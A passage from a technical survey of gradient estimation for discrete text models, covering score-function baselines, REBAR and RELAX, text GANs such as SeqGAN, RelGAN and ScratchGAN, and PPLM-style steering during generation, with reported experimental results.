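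The plain score-function gradient was too noisy for efficient learning. Dauncey and Wattenhofer therefore subtracted a baseline, the log-probability that an early layer of the same network assigned to each byte. They also multiplied rewards by 0.99 for every byte of distance from the decision, and subtracted the average over the batch at each position. The discounting introduces some bias, because a decision gets little credit for effects more than a few hundred bytes away.

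The table compares this method with two earlier straight-through methods, one by Nawrot and colleagues (2023) and one by Hwang and colleagues (2025). It gives each model's loss on held-out web text in bits per byte, where lower is better and the standard error is 0.003.

| How the model places boundaries | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 1.376 |
| Straight-through (Nawrot and colleagues) | 1.372 |
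| Straight-through (Hwang and colleagues) | 1.386 |
| Copied from byte-pair encoding | 1.299 |
| Score function | 1.297 |
| Score function, without access to earlier boundaries | 1.280 |

The straight-through methods did about as well as evenly spaced boundaries, which are not learned. The score-function models matched or beat byte-pair encoding and learned to place boundaries at spaces and line breaks, although the set-up included no information about words. On Python code, with models of 90 million parameters, the score function reached 0.568 bits per byte, compared with 0.769 for the method of Hwang and colleagues.

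The models are small, and the straight-through methods might do better at larger scale. Dauncey and Wattenhofer note that other groups saw the benefits of this type of architecture only with several hundred times as much training computation. They also acknowledge that straight-through methods have worked well for choosing which parts of a large network process each token, where each token requires so many decisions that a score-function estimate would be too noisy.

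The task is also easier for the score function than reward training is. Each decision has two options instead of tens of thousands, and a reward arrives at every byte instead of once at the end. The text is given, so the model generates none of its own input, and in the variant with the lowest loss, no boundary decision affects a later one. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how errors from soft tokens compound in generated text.

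## REBAR and RELAX: using a relaxation to reduce noise without adding bias

The score-function gradient is unbiased (correct on average) but noisy, while a relaxation gives gradients that are less noisy but biased. *REBAR* (Tucker, Mnih and colleagues, 2017) combines the two. It keeps the score-function gradient as the estimate and uses the relaxation only to predict and subtract part of its noise. If the relaxation is poor, the estimate stays noisy but is still unbiased.

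The subtraction uses a control variate, a quantity $g$ that fluctuates together with the estimate $h$ and whose average we know. The corrected estimate is

$$h - \eta\,\big(g - \mathbb{E}[g]\big)$$

The bracketed term averages zero, so the correction adds no bias for any scale $\eta$. With the best $\eta$, the variance falls to $1-\rho^2$ times its original value, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $h$ and $g$. A correlation of 0.95 leaves about 10% of the variance, and 0.5 leaves 75%.

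The simplest control variate comes from a baseline, which is the same number for every text sampled from a given prompt. The reward of a relaxed text changes with the sample, so it can follow the real reward more closely. We can't compute the average of the resulting control variate exactly, but we can estimate it with a pathwise gradient.

### Building REBAR

The program uses the same noisy logits to sample a token $D$ and compute the Gumbel-softmax's soft token $w$, so the reward model's scores $f(D)$ and $f(w)$ should be similar.

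The obvious control variate is the score-function gradient of the relaxed reward, whose average can be estimated with the pathwise gradient of $f(w)$. However, many noisy logits lead to the same token, and their score varies even when the token does not. Tucker and colleagues found that this control variate reduced the variance but did not beat existing methods.

Their solution was to draw a second soft token, $\tilde w$, from noise that would also have produced $D$. In the alarm-clock picture, $D$'s clock rang first. The time of that first ring does not depend on which clock it was, and every other clock's remaining wait is as random as if it had just started. The program can therefore draw a time for the first ring and add a fresh waiting time for each of the other clocks. These times are differentiable functions of the policy's probabilities. The full estimator is

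$$\hat g = \big[f(D) - \eta f(\tilde w)\big]\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(D) + \eta\,\nabla_\theta f(w) - \eta\,\nabla_\theta f(\tilde w)$$

The bias cancels because the estimator computes the gradient of the expected relaxed reward in two ways, adding the first and subtracting the second. The first way draws $w$ directly and averages $\nabla_\theta f(w)$. The second draws the token $D$, then the soft token $\tilde w$ that goes with it. The weights then affect the relaxed reward by changing which token is drawn, which contributes $f(\tilde w)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(D)$, and by shifting the soft token, which contributes $\nabla_\theta f(\tilde w)$. Both ways give the same gradient on average, so the terms multiplied by $\eta$ average to zero.

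The two-token model at $\theta = 0$ confirms this. The table gives the average of each part at temperature 1 with $\eta = 1$, for the three reward functions used earlier.

| Reward $f(x)$ | Score-function part | Gradient through $w$ | Gradient through $\tilde w$, subtracted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.125 | 0.167 | −0.042 | 0.25 |
| $x^3$ | 0.141 | 0.150 | −0.041 | 0.25 |
| $x - \sin(2\pi x)/\pi$ | 0.024 | 0.268 | −0.042 | 0.25 |

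The total is right even for the wavy function, for which the straight-through estimate was −0.25. The reward model's behavior between tokens now affects only the noise in the estimate.

With a single token, REBAR has no advantage over a baseline of 0.5, which already removes all the noise. REBAR does help in the example with 101 tokens, where only the first determines the reward. The standard deviation of the gradient was 2.5 with a baseline, but it is about 0.79 with REBAR at temperature 0.1 and $\eta = 1$, which reduces the variance to about a tenth. The relaxed reward accounts for nearly all of the real reward, so little is left to credit wrongly to the other 100 tokens. This example favors REBAR because its reward is exactly linear between tokens and no token depends on an earlier one.

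Both $\eta$ and the temperature can be tuned during training to reduce the variance, $\mathbb{E}[\hat g^2] - \mathbb{E}[\hat g]^2$. The second term is the same for every setting because the estimator is unbiased, so lowering $\mathbb{E}[\hat g^2]$ lowers the variance, and its gradient with respect to these parameters can be estimated from a single sample. A plain relaxation cannot use this method, because changing its temperature also changes its bias.

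### RELAX and learned surrogates

REBAR needs a reward that accepts soft tokens and has a derivative. Grathwohl, Choi and colleagues (2017) removed this requirement in *Backpropagation through the Void* with an estimator called RELAX. They replaced $\eta f$ in the terms for soft tokens with a neural network surrogate $c_\phi$, trained to minimise the variance of the gradient. The estimator is unbiased for any $c_\phi$, so the real reward could come from a unit test.

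RELAX can also help when the derivative exists but often points the wrong way. In one toy problem, the loss is $(b - 0.499)^2$ for a single binary variable $b$. This is 0.249 at $b=0$ and 0.251 at $b=1$, so the best policy always picks 0. The relaxed loss is lowest near the middle, so for about half of the draws its slope points away from the best answer. REBAR corrects this on average, but the correction adds noise. Grathwohl and colleagues trained a surrogate that sloped the right way everywhere, and RELAX learned faster than both REBAR and the plain score-function estimator.

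### Results on autoencoders and control tasks

Tucker and colleagues trained autoencoders with layers of 200 binary variables on images of handwritten digits and letters. The table gives the training loss in nats, where lower is better. "Linear" and "nonlinear" describe the connections between layers.

| Data and model | Score function, learned baseline | Gumbel-softmax | REBAR |
|---|---|---|---|
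| Digits, one linear layer | 112.5 | 111.3 | 111.6 |
| Digits, two linear layers | 99.6 | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Digits, nonlinear | 102.2 | 102.8 | 101.1 |
| Letters, one linear layer | 117.4 | 117.2 | 116.8 |
| Letters, two linear layers | 110.0 | 110.0 | 109.0 |
| Letters, nonlinear | 110.4 | 110.6 | 108.7 |

REBAR's gains are consistent but small, and they did not reliably carry over to new images. On letters with the nonlinear model, REBAR's test loss was 118.0, higher than the score function's 116.6. Tucker and colleagues attributed this mainly to overfitting. They also compared the methods at equal numbers of training steps, although a REBAR step takes twice as much computation as a score-function step.

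For RELAX, Grathwohl and colleagues added a small learned network to REBAR's relaxed reward. On the linear models, this improved the final training loss by at most 0.4 nats, but training was faster. On the one-layer model of letters, RELAX matched REBAR's best validation score after 566 passes through the data, while REBAR needed 2,086. The nonlinear RELAX models never matched REBAR's validation score, and overfitting was again the suspected cause.

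"Backpropagation through the Void", the paper that introduced RELAX, also reports tests on three small control tasks, where the surrogate had to work without a derivative of the reward. It compares RELAX with advantage actor-critic, which learns a baseline that depends on the current state but not on the action.

| Task | Episodes to solve, actor-critic | Episodes to solve, learned surrogate |
|---|---|---|
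| Cart-pole | 1,152 | 472 |
| Lunar lander | 162,374 | 68,712 |
| Inverted pendulum | 6,243 | 2,067 |

These are large savings, averaged over five runs. However, the inverted pendulum has continuous actions, so it needs no relaxation, and the other two results used a slightly biased sampler. In those two tasks, the policy networks had two layers of ten units, and each update used one episode, so there were no other samples to use as a baseline.

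### Extra samples instead of soft inputs

REBAR and RELAX evaluate the reward or surrogate three times per sample, once on the real token and twice on soft ones. The same compute could be used to evaluate three real samples. Averaging three independent estimates cuts the variance to a third, and a control variate that uses as much compute matches that reduction only if its correlation with the estimate is at least 0.82. With extra samples, each one can also use the average reward of the others as a baseline, which takes no further evaluations.

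Dong, Mnih and Tucker (2020), in *DisARM*, compared RELAX with this leave-one-out baseline at two samples per step. They again trained autoencoders with 200 binary variables, and the table gives the training loss.

| Images | Linear, leave-one-out | Linear, RELAX | Nonlinear, leave-one-out | Nonlinear, RELAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 116.6 | 115.9 | 102.5 | 102.5 |
| Clothing | 256.3 | 255.8 | 237.7 | 238.2 |
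| Letters | 121.7 | 120.8 | 115.3 | 116.6 |

RELAX won on every linear model and on none of the nonlinear ones, and it took nearly twice as long to train. A reward model is highly nonlinear, so the nonlinear results in the right-hand columns are probably the better guide to language models, although these networks are tiny by comparison.

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Estimation with Discrete Stein Operators*, compared RELAX with three multi-sample methods, allowing each method three reward evaluations per step. RELAX came last on all three sets of black-and-white images. On greyscale images, where the rewards vary more, it came first or second, level with or narrowly behind their own method, RODEO. RODEO also uses the reward's slopes in a control variate, but takes them only at real samples. The version they tested needs more computation in proportion to the number of values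 each variable can take. For variables with many values, they recommend a version that compares each sample with only a few neighbouring ones.

Researchers have tried to reduce the computation both approaches need. *Improved Gradient-Based Optimization Over Discrete Distributions* describes a variant of RELAX that needs about 40% less computation and can reduce noise by allowing some bias. *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) avoids evaluating duplicate samples and obtains a control variate with no extra evaluations.

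For language models, *Back to Basics* (2024) recommends the leave-one-out baseline over a moving average of past rewards, though it notes that leave-one-out takes extra sampling time. Like any score-function method, this baseline works with verifiable rewards. RELAX can too in principle, but Dong and colleagues point out that its strong results on autoencoders depended on a built-in relaxation of the reward, with only a small learned adjustment. A surrogate for text would have to learn to score whole sequences of soft tokens from scratch. Training it would also require differentiating the squared policy gradient, which takes a lot of computation for a policy with billions of weights. This last obstacle is inferred from the method, and none of these experiments measured it at that scale.

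### Longer sequences

Text is harder to handle because each token depends on the ones before it. Tucker and colleagues extended REBAR to networks with several layers of random variables, each sampled given the previous layer. To correct the gradient for one layer, their method keeps the discrete samples in the earlier layers and relaxes everything from that layer onwards, so it needs one pass through the network per layer. If each token counts as a layer, a text of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 relaxed continuations.

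They also derived a version that needs only two evaluations of the reward, but warned that in deep networks "the continuous path will eventually diverge from the discrete path". In a language model, the soft text and the real text would drift apart until their rewards were almost uncorrelated. Tuning would then shrink $\eta$ towards zero, and REBAR would compute the ordinary score-function gradient with more computation. This is a plausible reason why REBAR would fail on long texts, but it is untested. There is no sign of it with up to four linear layers of binary variables. Dong and colleagues measured a training loss of 113.6 for RELAX and 114.8 for leave-one-out at four layers, a slightly larger gap than at one layer.

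In *ReGAN*, Balagopalan, Ravaut and colleagues (2018) tested the methods on sequences. Their policy was a small recurrent network that wrote strings such as "x+x-x", alternating between x and one of four operators. The reward came from a second network that learned to tell generated strings from correct ones. With strings of three symbols, RELAX learned faster than REBAR and the score function, produced better strings, and had the lowest gradient variance. With fifteen symbols, it did slightly worse than the score function, and its gradient variance was very noisy. This is consistent with a loss of correlation, but Balagopalan and colleagues call the result inconclusive, and they tracked the gradient variance for only one of the policy's parameters.

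More recent work has also used small models. Wang and Bui applied REBAR's idea in one of their variants of ReinMax, with a straight-through Gumbel-softmax gradient as the control variate and Gumbel-Rao as the estimate of its average. The usual Gumbel-Rao code omits a derivative, so the correction does not cancel exactly and adds some bias. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) instead starts from the leave-one-out estimator and adds further control variates.

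## Text GANs: both gradients tried on the same problem

The string-writing model of Balagopalan and colleagues was a small generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network, the generator, produces samples, and another, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a sample came from the training data rather than from the generator. Training alternates between making the discriminator more accurate and training the generator to raise the discriminator's scores for its samples. GANs first succeeded with images. Pixel values can change by small amounts, so the gradient of the discriminator's score can pass back through the image into the generator. This is a pathwise gradient.

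In a text GAN, the generator is the policy and the discriminator is the reward model, so sampling blocks the gradient as usual. Between 2016 and 2019, some researchers trained text GANs with score-function gradients and others used relaxations. They all wanted a generator that produces text like its training data, and their methods had to compete with maximum-likelihood training, the standard way to pretrain a language model. Maximum-likelihood training raises the log-probability of each token of real text given the real tokens before it. A model trained this way is never trained to continue its own text, a mismatch called exposure bias. Many researchers blamed exposure bias for incoherent samples and hoped that GANs would fix it, because a GAN's generator learns from its own samples.

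### A reward that changes during training

Write $D(y)$ for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that text $y$ is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the following quantity and the generator to lower it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \text{data}}\big[\log D(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log(1-D(y))\big]$$

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(y)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p_{\text{data}}(y)+\pi_\theta(y)}$$

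A sentence that the generator writes as often as it occurs in the data scores 0.5. If the generator writes it ten times as often as that, the score falls to 1/11, or about 0.09. In theory this keeps the generator's output varied. But with a frozen reward and no KL penalty, the best policy writes the highest-scoring text every time.

Real discriminators fall well short of this ideal. Most sentences occur once or never in the training data, so a discriminator can't compare frequencies and has to rely on features that many sentences share. It also lags whenever the generator changes.

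### SeqGAN and MaskGAN

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, used the score-function gradient. Their discriminator could score only finished sentences. To reward a single token, they kept the sentence up to that token, had the generator complete it $N$ times, and averaged the scores:

$$Q(y_1,\dots,y_t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D\big(y_1,\dots,y_t,\ \text{completion}_n\big)$$

These completions are called Monte Carlo rollouts. Averaging over them removes much of the noise that later tokens add to an early token's reward, but it requires $19N$ completions for a text of 20 tokens.

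For a controlled test, Yu and colleagues used a recurrent network with random weights as an "oracle" that defined the true distribution. They sampled 10,000 training sequences of 20 tokens from it. The oracle assigns a probability to every sequence, so they could also score the trained models' output by its average negative log-likelihood under the oracle, where lower is better. Random tokens scored 10.31, maximum likelihood 9.04, and SeqGAN 8.74. Policy-gradient training on a fixed reward, BLEU, which measures the overlap of short word sequences with reference texts, scored 8.95.

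They also trained models on 16,394 Chinese quatrains and asked 70 experts which poems people had written. The experts attributed 54% of SeqGAN's poems to people, compared with 42% of those from a model trained by maximum likelihood and 60% of the real poems. These are good results, but both tests measure only the quality of individual texts.

SeqGAN was also sensitive to its training schedule. When the generator was updated many times for each discriminator update, it improved quickly at first, but then the outdated discriminator's scores became misleading. Training was stable when the discriminator was updated often enough to keep up with the generator.

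In *MASKGAN*, Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai (2018) avoided rollouts by training a discriminator that scores every token. Their generator fills in blanks in a real text, and the reward for each filled-in word is the log of the discriminator's probability that the word is real. The discriminator also receives the text with its blanks, because otherwise it can't identify the wrong word. In "the director director guided the series", either "director" might be the error, and without the blanked text the discriminator gave both the same probability of being real.

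MaskGAN's baseline comes from a critic, an extra output of the discriminator that predicts future reward. This baseline reduced the variance of the gradient estimates by about a factor of ten. Fedus and colleagues compared MaskGAN with a model of the same architecture trained by maximum likelihood. On 40-word film reviews, human raters preferred MaskGAN's text in 44% of pairs and the other model's in 18%. On 20-word news extracts the margin was smaller, at 35% to 26%. When MaskGAN's reviews were paired with real ones, raters preferred MaskGAN's in 17% of pairs and the real ones in 62%.

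MaskGAN did worse on other measures. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and a perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. Before adversarial training, the generator's perplexity on real text was below 90 on both data sets. The model that produced the final samples had a perplexity of 400, so it had become much worse at predicting what people write, although its own sentences looked better. Its samples were also more repetitive, with 88.2% of four-word sequences unique, compared with 92.6% for the likelihood-trained model.

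### Gumbel-softmax generators

Kusner and Hernández-Lobato (2016), in *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution*, tried the relaxation on a toy problem. They generated 5,000 arithmetic expressions of up to 12 characters, such as "x+x-x/x", and padded the shorter ones with spaces. The generator and discriminator were both recurrent networks. They lowered the Gumbel-softmax temperature from 5 to 1 over the first half of training and then held it constant.

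They judged the output by eye and reported no score. Some samples came close to the training data, but many of the published ones break the grammar by starting with an operator or placing several in a row. The experiment shows little more than that a relaxed text GAN can learn something about the order of symbols. According to *A survey on text generation using generative adversarial networks* (2022), this architecture only matched a pretrained recurrent network and performed much worse than RelGAN.

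In *RelGAN*, Nie, Narodytska and Patel (2019) combined the Gumbel-softmax with two changes to the networks. The generator has a relational memory, a table whose rows store separate pieces of information and interact through self-attention. This memory helps the generator keep track of distant words. The discriminator computes several different embeddings of each text and scores them all, which gives the generator a more informative gradient. *Adversarial Sub-sequence for Text Generation* (2019) points out that each of these embeddings covers the whole sequence.

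Nie and colleagues describe RelGAN as the first GAN to generate realistic text using a Gumbel-softmax relaxation, and they report better quality and diversity than the best text GANs of the time. A single parameter controls the balance between quality and diversity. *Adversarial System Variant Approximation to Quantify Process Model Generalization* (2020), which applies RelGAN to records of business processes, identifies this parameter as the inverse of the Gumbel-softmax temperature.

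RelGAN is the best evidence from this period that relaxations can work on text. But it changed the generator, the discriminator and the gradient together, so a win over SeqGAN doesn't show how much the gradient contributed. It also depended on likelihood training. *Improvement in Machine Translation with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) notes that RelGAN pretrains only its generator, while other text GANs pretrain both networks.

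### Discriminators that detect soft tokens

A relaxed GAN has a problem that a frozen reward model does not, because its discriminator learns to separate real text from generated text by any difference it can find. The easiest difference is often the format. A real token is a one-hot vector, with a single 1 among zeros, while a soft token has several nonzero weights. The discriminator can separate the two perfectly by checking whether the largest weight equals 1, without learning anything about language.

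The survey *Neural Language Generation* (2020) describes a character-level GAN by Gulrajani and colleagues (2017) with this set-up. Its discriminator compared one-hot vectors for real text with the generator's softmax probabilities. Training penalised steep gradients in the discriminator. This limits how sharply the score can change between a mixture of characters and a real character, but it does not remove the difference between them.

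The two-token model shows the effect of training against such a discriminator. Suppose the discriminator's score is the sum of the squared weights, $w^2+(1-w)^2$. This equals 1 for either real token, so the true gradient is zero, but it is lower for any mixture. At temperature 1, the average Gumbel-softmax gradient is +0.06 at $\theta = 1$, where token A has probability 0.73, and −0.06 at $\theta=-1$, where token B has that probability. Training therefore increases the probability of whichever token is already more likely. Confident predictions produce vectors closer to one-hot, which score higher, so the generator becomes less varied without producing better text.

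Kusner and Hernández-Lobato reduced the difference in format by softening the real text too. They gave the correct character a probability of about 0.9, divided the rest among the other characters, and applied the Gumbel-softmax to the result. They do not discuss the fact that this corrupts most of the real text the discriminator learns from. By the Gumbel-max trick, a wrong character gets the largest weight about 10% of the time, so the correct character has the largest weight at every position in only about 28% of 12-character training strings (0.9¹²).

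Lowering the temperature also narrows the difference, and straight-through gradients remove it. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) lists a straight-through version among its unsuccessful attempts. The paper gives no details beyond the loss function, so the failure is weak evidence about the estimator, but it suggests that removing the difference was not enough. A generator that produced word embeddings directly, all at once, for a discriminator that read embeddings also failed.

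### The temperature sweep

Many early papers on text GANs reported gains in quality without checking diversity. A model that writes one good sentence repeatedly gets an excellent score from an oracle or from BLEU. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that likelihood-trained models can also easily trade diversity for quality.

They used the sampling temperature $\alpha$, which divides a trained model's logits before the softmax. This is separate from the Gumbel-softmax temperature, which is used during training. If the two-token model gives A a probability of 0.9, sampling at $\alpha = 0.5$ raises it to 0.988. Lowering the temperature makes the text safer and more repetitive, and requires no further training.

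On Yu and colleagues' oracle test, where lower is better, published GAN scores ranged from 8.74 for SeqGAN to 6.91 for the best. A likelihood-trained model scored 9.40 at temperature 1, 5.50 at 0.4, and 4.58 at 0.001. At 0.001 the model beats every GAN even though it produces the same sequence each time, so the test can't show that GANs write better.

Caccia and colleagues therefore compared models over a range of temperatures, plotting quality against diversity. One model is clearly better than another if it can produce higher-quality text at every level of diversity. The table gives single points for sentences from a news data set. BLEU-5 measures how much a model's samples overlap with real text in sequences of up to five words, and higher is better. Self-BLEU-5 measures how much the samples overlap with each other, so lower means more varied.

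| Source of text | BLEU-5 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| RankGAN | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The likelihood-trained model beats LeakGAN, a score-function GAN whose discriminator passes extra information to the generator, on both quality and diversity. SeqGAN's text is more varied than the likelihood-trained model's but much worse in quality, so a fair comparison requires testing the full range of temperatures. Over that range, maximum likelihood produced higher-quality text than every GAN at every level of diversity. TextGAN, which avoids the score function by matching features of real and generated text, produces text with almost no diversity.

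The comparison's setup favored the score-function GANs. Because many official implementations were hard to reproduce, Caccia and colleagues built their own GAN from the published improvements and searched 300 configurations of it, six times as many as they tried for the likelihood-trained model. The best GAN configurations had the smallest learning rate and a lot of pretraining, which suggests that they did well by staying close to the likelihood solution. The generator's entropy, a measure of its variety, dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began.

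They also tested two methods with fully differentiable objectives. FM-GAN, which matches the features of real and generated text, did worse than maximum likelihood on the news data. Cooperative training (CoT) did as well as maximum likelihood on the oracle's data but worse on real text. They did not test RelGAN, the strongest Gumbel-softmax GAN.

BLEU is a poor measure of text quality. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues built a simple model that picks each word from counts of five-word sequences. Its BLEU-5 score was almost the same as that of real text, 20.67 against 20.73 on a scale of 100, although its sentences made little sense. However, Caccia and colleagues based their conclusion on another test as well. They trained a language model on each generator's samples and measured how well it predicted real text. This test penalises both bad sentences and missing variety, and maximum likelihood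 again gave better results than GAN training.

### ScratchGAN

Pretraining makes these results hard to interpret, because a GAN that starts from a likelihood-trained model and barely changes will produce text of about the same quality. Without pretraining, most text GANs hardly learned. An untrained generator produces random words, the discriminator quickly learns to reject every sample, and the score-function gradient has no good samples to reinforce. Press, Bar and colleagues (2017) trained a character-level GAN from scratch in *Language Generation with Recurrent Generative Adversarial Networks without Pre-training*, but they used continuous relaxations and started with short texts.

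de Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained a word-level GAN from scratch using only score-function gradients. Their discriminator, a recurrent network, scores every prefix of a sentence, and each new word gets the reward

$$r_t = 2D(y_1,\dots,y_t)-1$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. A word's total credit is its own reward plus discounted later rewards. Even when a sentence as a whole is obviously fake, some of its openings are more plausible than others, so the generator has something to learn from at the start.

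The best discount factor on the news data was 0.23 per word, which credits a word with only about 5% of the reward two positions later. Words need little credit for later rewards, because each reward already reflects how well its own word fits everything before it. Discounting this heavily largely keeps noise from growing with length. The exact discount was not critical, since values across the whole range from 0 to 1 worked.

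Large batches helped most. They lower the variance of the gradient and make adversarial training steadier, and the best models used 512 sentences per update on news and 768 on Wikipedia text. Regularising the discriminator to keep it from memorising the training data also helped a lot. Training was stable across 50 runs with different random seeds, and none collapsed.

ScratchGAN came close to maximum likelihood but did not clearly beat it. It did slightly better on Fréchet embedding distance, which compares the statistics of sentence embeddings for real and generated text. Its perplexity was far worse, at 154 compared with 42 for maximum likelihood and 5,725 for random words, but likelihood training has an advantage on this measure because it minimises perplexity directly. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues picked their best GAN by its Fréchet distance on validation data but their best likelihood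 model by its perplexity, which may partly explain the GAN's small lead on Fréchet distance. In a third comparison, based on separate language models, the likelihood-trained model's samples were more diverse.

### Why likelihood training was hard to beat

Neither score-function GANs nor relaxed GANs clearly improved on maximum likelihood, so errors in the relaxation can't fully explain the failure. SeqGAN used an unbiased gradient and its discriminator received discrete tokens, but it still lost diversity and did not clearly beat maximum likelihood. Caccia and colleagues conclude that exposure bias, the problem GANs were meant to solve, was less harmful than the difficulties of adversarial training on discrete text.

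A short derivation in de Masson d'Autume and colleagues' paper helps to explain the gap. Likelihood training is itself a score-function method with a special reward, $p_{\text{data}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{data}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The right-hand side can be estimated from samples of real text, without knowing $p_{\text{data}}$. Every training example is then good text, whereas GAN training depends on finding good text among samples from a bad generator, using a discriminator that is still being trained. When the goal is only to imitate the data, likelihood training provides a better signal with less computation.

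The record is much less clear about which of the two gradients is better. de Masson d'Autume and colleagues cite a 2018 evaluation by Semeniuta and colleagues for the claim that GANs trained on discrete text had been more successful than relaxed ones. Fedus and colleagues made a similar remark the same year. RelGAN's reported results a year later favored relaxation. All of these models were small by current standards, and the news sentences had at most 50 tokens, so the errors that relaxations accumulate over long texts had few steps over which to build up.

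ScratchGAN suggests that much of the trouble with score-function gradients was practical. It used the same basic estimator as SeqGAN but needed no pretraining, thanks to larger batches, a reward for every word and a better-regularised discriminator. Work on text GANs produced no comparable success with a relaxation. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues report that RelGAN, which uses a relaxation, did better than random without pretraining but needed pretraining to match likelihood-trained models.

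### Discriminators for pretrained language models

Adversarial training has since returned. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a shift in how it is used, from generating text from scratch to making existing models more robust and better aligned. In the paper's method, a single language model acts as both generator and discriminator.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) provides the clearest comparison with likelihood training. Chi, Wu and colleagues trained small "student" models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, using only its written answers. The discriminator started as a copy of the student with an extra output for the score, and learned to score GPT-5-Chat's answer to a prompt above the student's. They trained the student with GRPO, a score-function method.

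Both networks first went through one epoch of warm-up, in which the student learned from the teacher's answers by maximum likelihood. The student in the table is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o graded the answers against references it had written. The teacher scored 51.7 on the chat test.

| Training | Chat test | Average of three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
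| Adversarial, with both warm-ups | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| Adversarial, no student warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Adversarial, no discriminator warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

The adversarial method beat likelihood training for all five students under equal training budgets. The gains were a point or two in scores given by another language model, but human raters also preferred the adversarial student more than half the time in nearly all comparisons. The student without its own warm-up still did better than likelihood training alone, but it was already a capable chat model. Using an untrained discriminator cancelled the gains, so the balance between the two networks still matters.

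The goal had also become easier for a GAN, because a chat model needs only one good answer to a prompt, whereas the earlier GANs had to reproduce the whole variety of a data set. In a toy experiment, Chi and colleagues found that likelihood training spread the student's probability over all of the teacher's outputs, while adversarial training concentrated it on those the student could reproduce well. They consider this an advantage for distillation, though it would count as a loss of diversity by the standards of the temperature sweep.

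Continually updating the discriminator protected against reward exploitation. When Chi and colleagues froze a trained discriminator and used it as an ordinary reward model, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. When they kept updating it, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. The exploitation occurred under score-function gradients, so discrete tokens did not prevent it.

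Other recent methods combine a discriminator with a verifiable reward. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a discriminator compares a model's answers with human ones, but its score counts only if the answer passes an automatic check. The discriminator trains only on answers that pass, so it can't tell the two apart by spotting wrong answers. It trains alone for the first 20 steps, and a store of recent samples helps it keep detecting mistakes it has already learned to detect. This method also trains the generator with GRPO.

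*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) returns to dense rewards. Its discriminator is a language model that judges each logical step of a mathematical solution and is trained alongside the policy to find errors in the reasoning. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the method scored higher than strong reinforcement-learning baselines, by 7.3 points with a seven-billion-parameter model and 10.0 points with an eight-billion-parameter model.

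*TAD* (2026) applies the adversarial approach to robot control, with a discriminator that scores features of a robot's behaviour instead of text. Its policy starts from supervised training on different demonstrations from the teacher's, and its discriminator gets no separate warm-up, so the policy and the teacher can be easy to tell apart early in training.

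## Steering text with gradients during generation

The methods described so far use the reward to change the policy's weights. A program can also use gradients to improve a single text during generation without changing the weights. Backpropagation can compute the gradient of a score with respect to the network's activations (the numbers its layers pass to one another) and input embeddings. The program adjusts these values to raise the score of the current text, then discards the changes. This avoids a training run, but every new text needs its own gradient steps.

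### PPLM: changing the cache

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM and used it to steer a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters towards chosen topics and sentiments. GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. For each token it has processed, a transformer stores a key vector and a value vector in every layer, and later tokens depend on earlier ones only through this cache. PPLM shifts the cached vectors, which changes how the earlier text affects later tokens without changing the text itself.

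An attribute model supplies the score, $\log p(a\mid x)$, where $a$ is the attribute and $x$ the text. For topics, the attribute model is a list of words, and the score is the log of the total probability that GPT-2 assigns to those words as the next token. For sentiment, it is a single-layer classifier trained on film reviews. PPLM generates each token as follows.

1. GPT-2 computes the next token's probabilities from the cache $H$ plus a shift $\Delta H$, which starts at zero.
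2. The attribute model computes its score, and a backward pass gives the slope of the score with respect to the shift. The program then updates the shift:

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_{\Delta H}\log p(a\mid H+\Delta H)}{\lVert\nabla_{\Delta H}\log p(a\mid H+\Delta H)\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

3. The program repeats these two steps, three times for topics and ten times for sentiment.
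4. GPT-2 computes new probabilities $\tilde p$ from the shifted cache. The program mixes them with the original probabilities $p$ in proportion to $\tilde p^{\,g}\,p^{\,1-g}$, with $g$ usually between 0.8 and 0.95.
5. The program samples a real token from the mixture and moves on to the next position.

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the program rescales the gradient. The update also includes a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, for moving $\tilde p$ away from $p$. Dathathri and colleagues warn that without such restraints, the text soon turns into "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples". The mixing is a weak restraint by itself. If steering raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.1, mixing with $g = 0.9$ reduces it only to about 0.06, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

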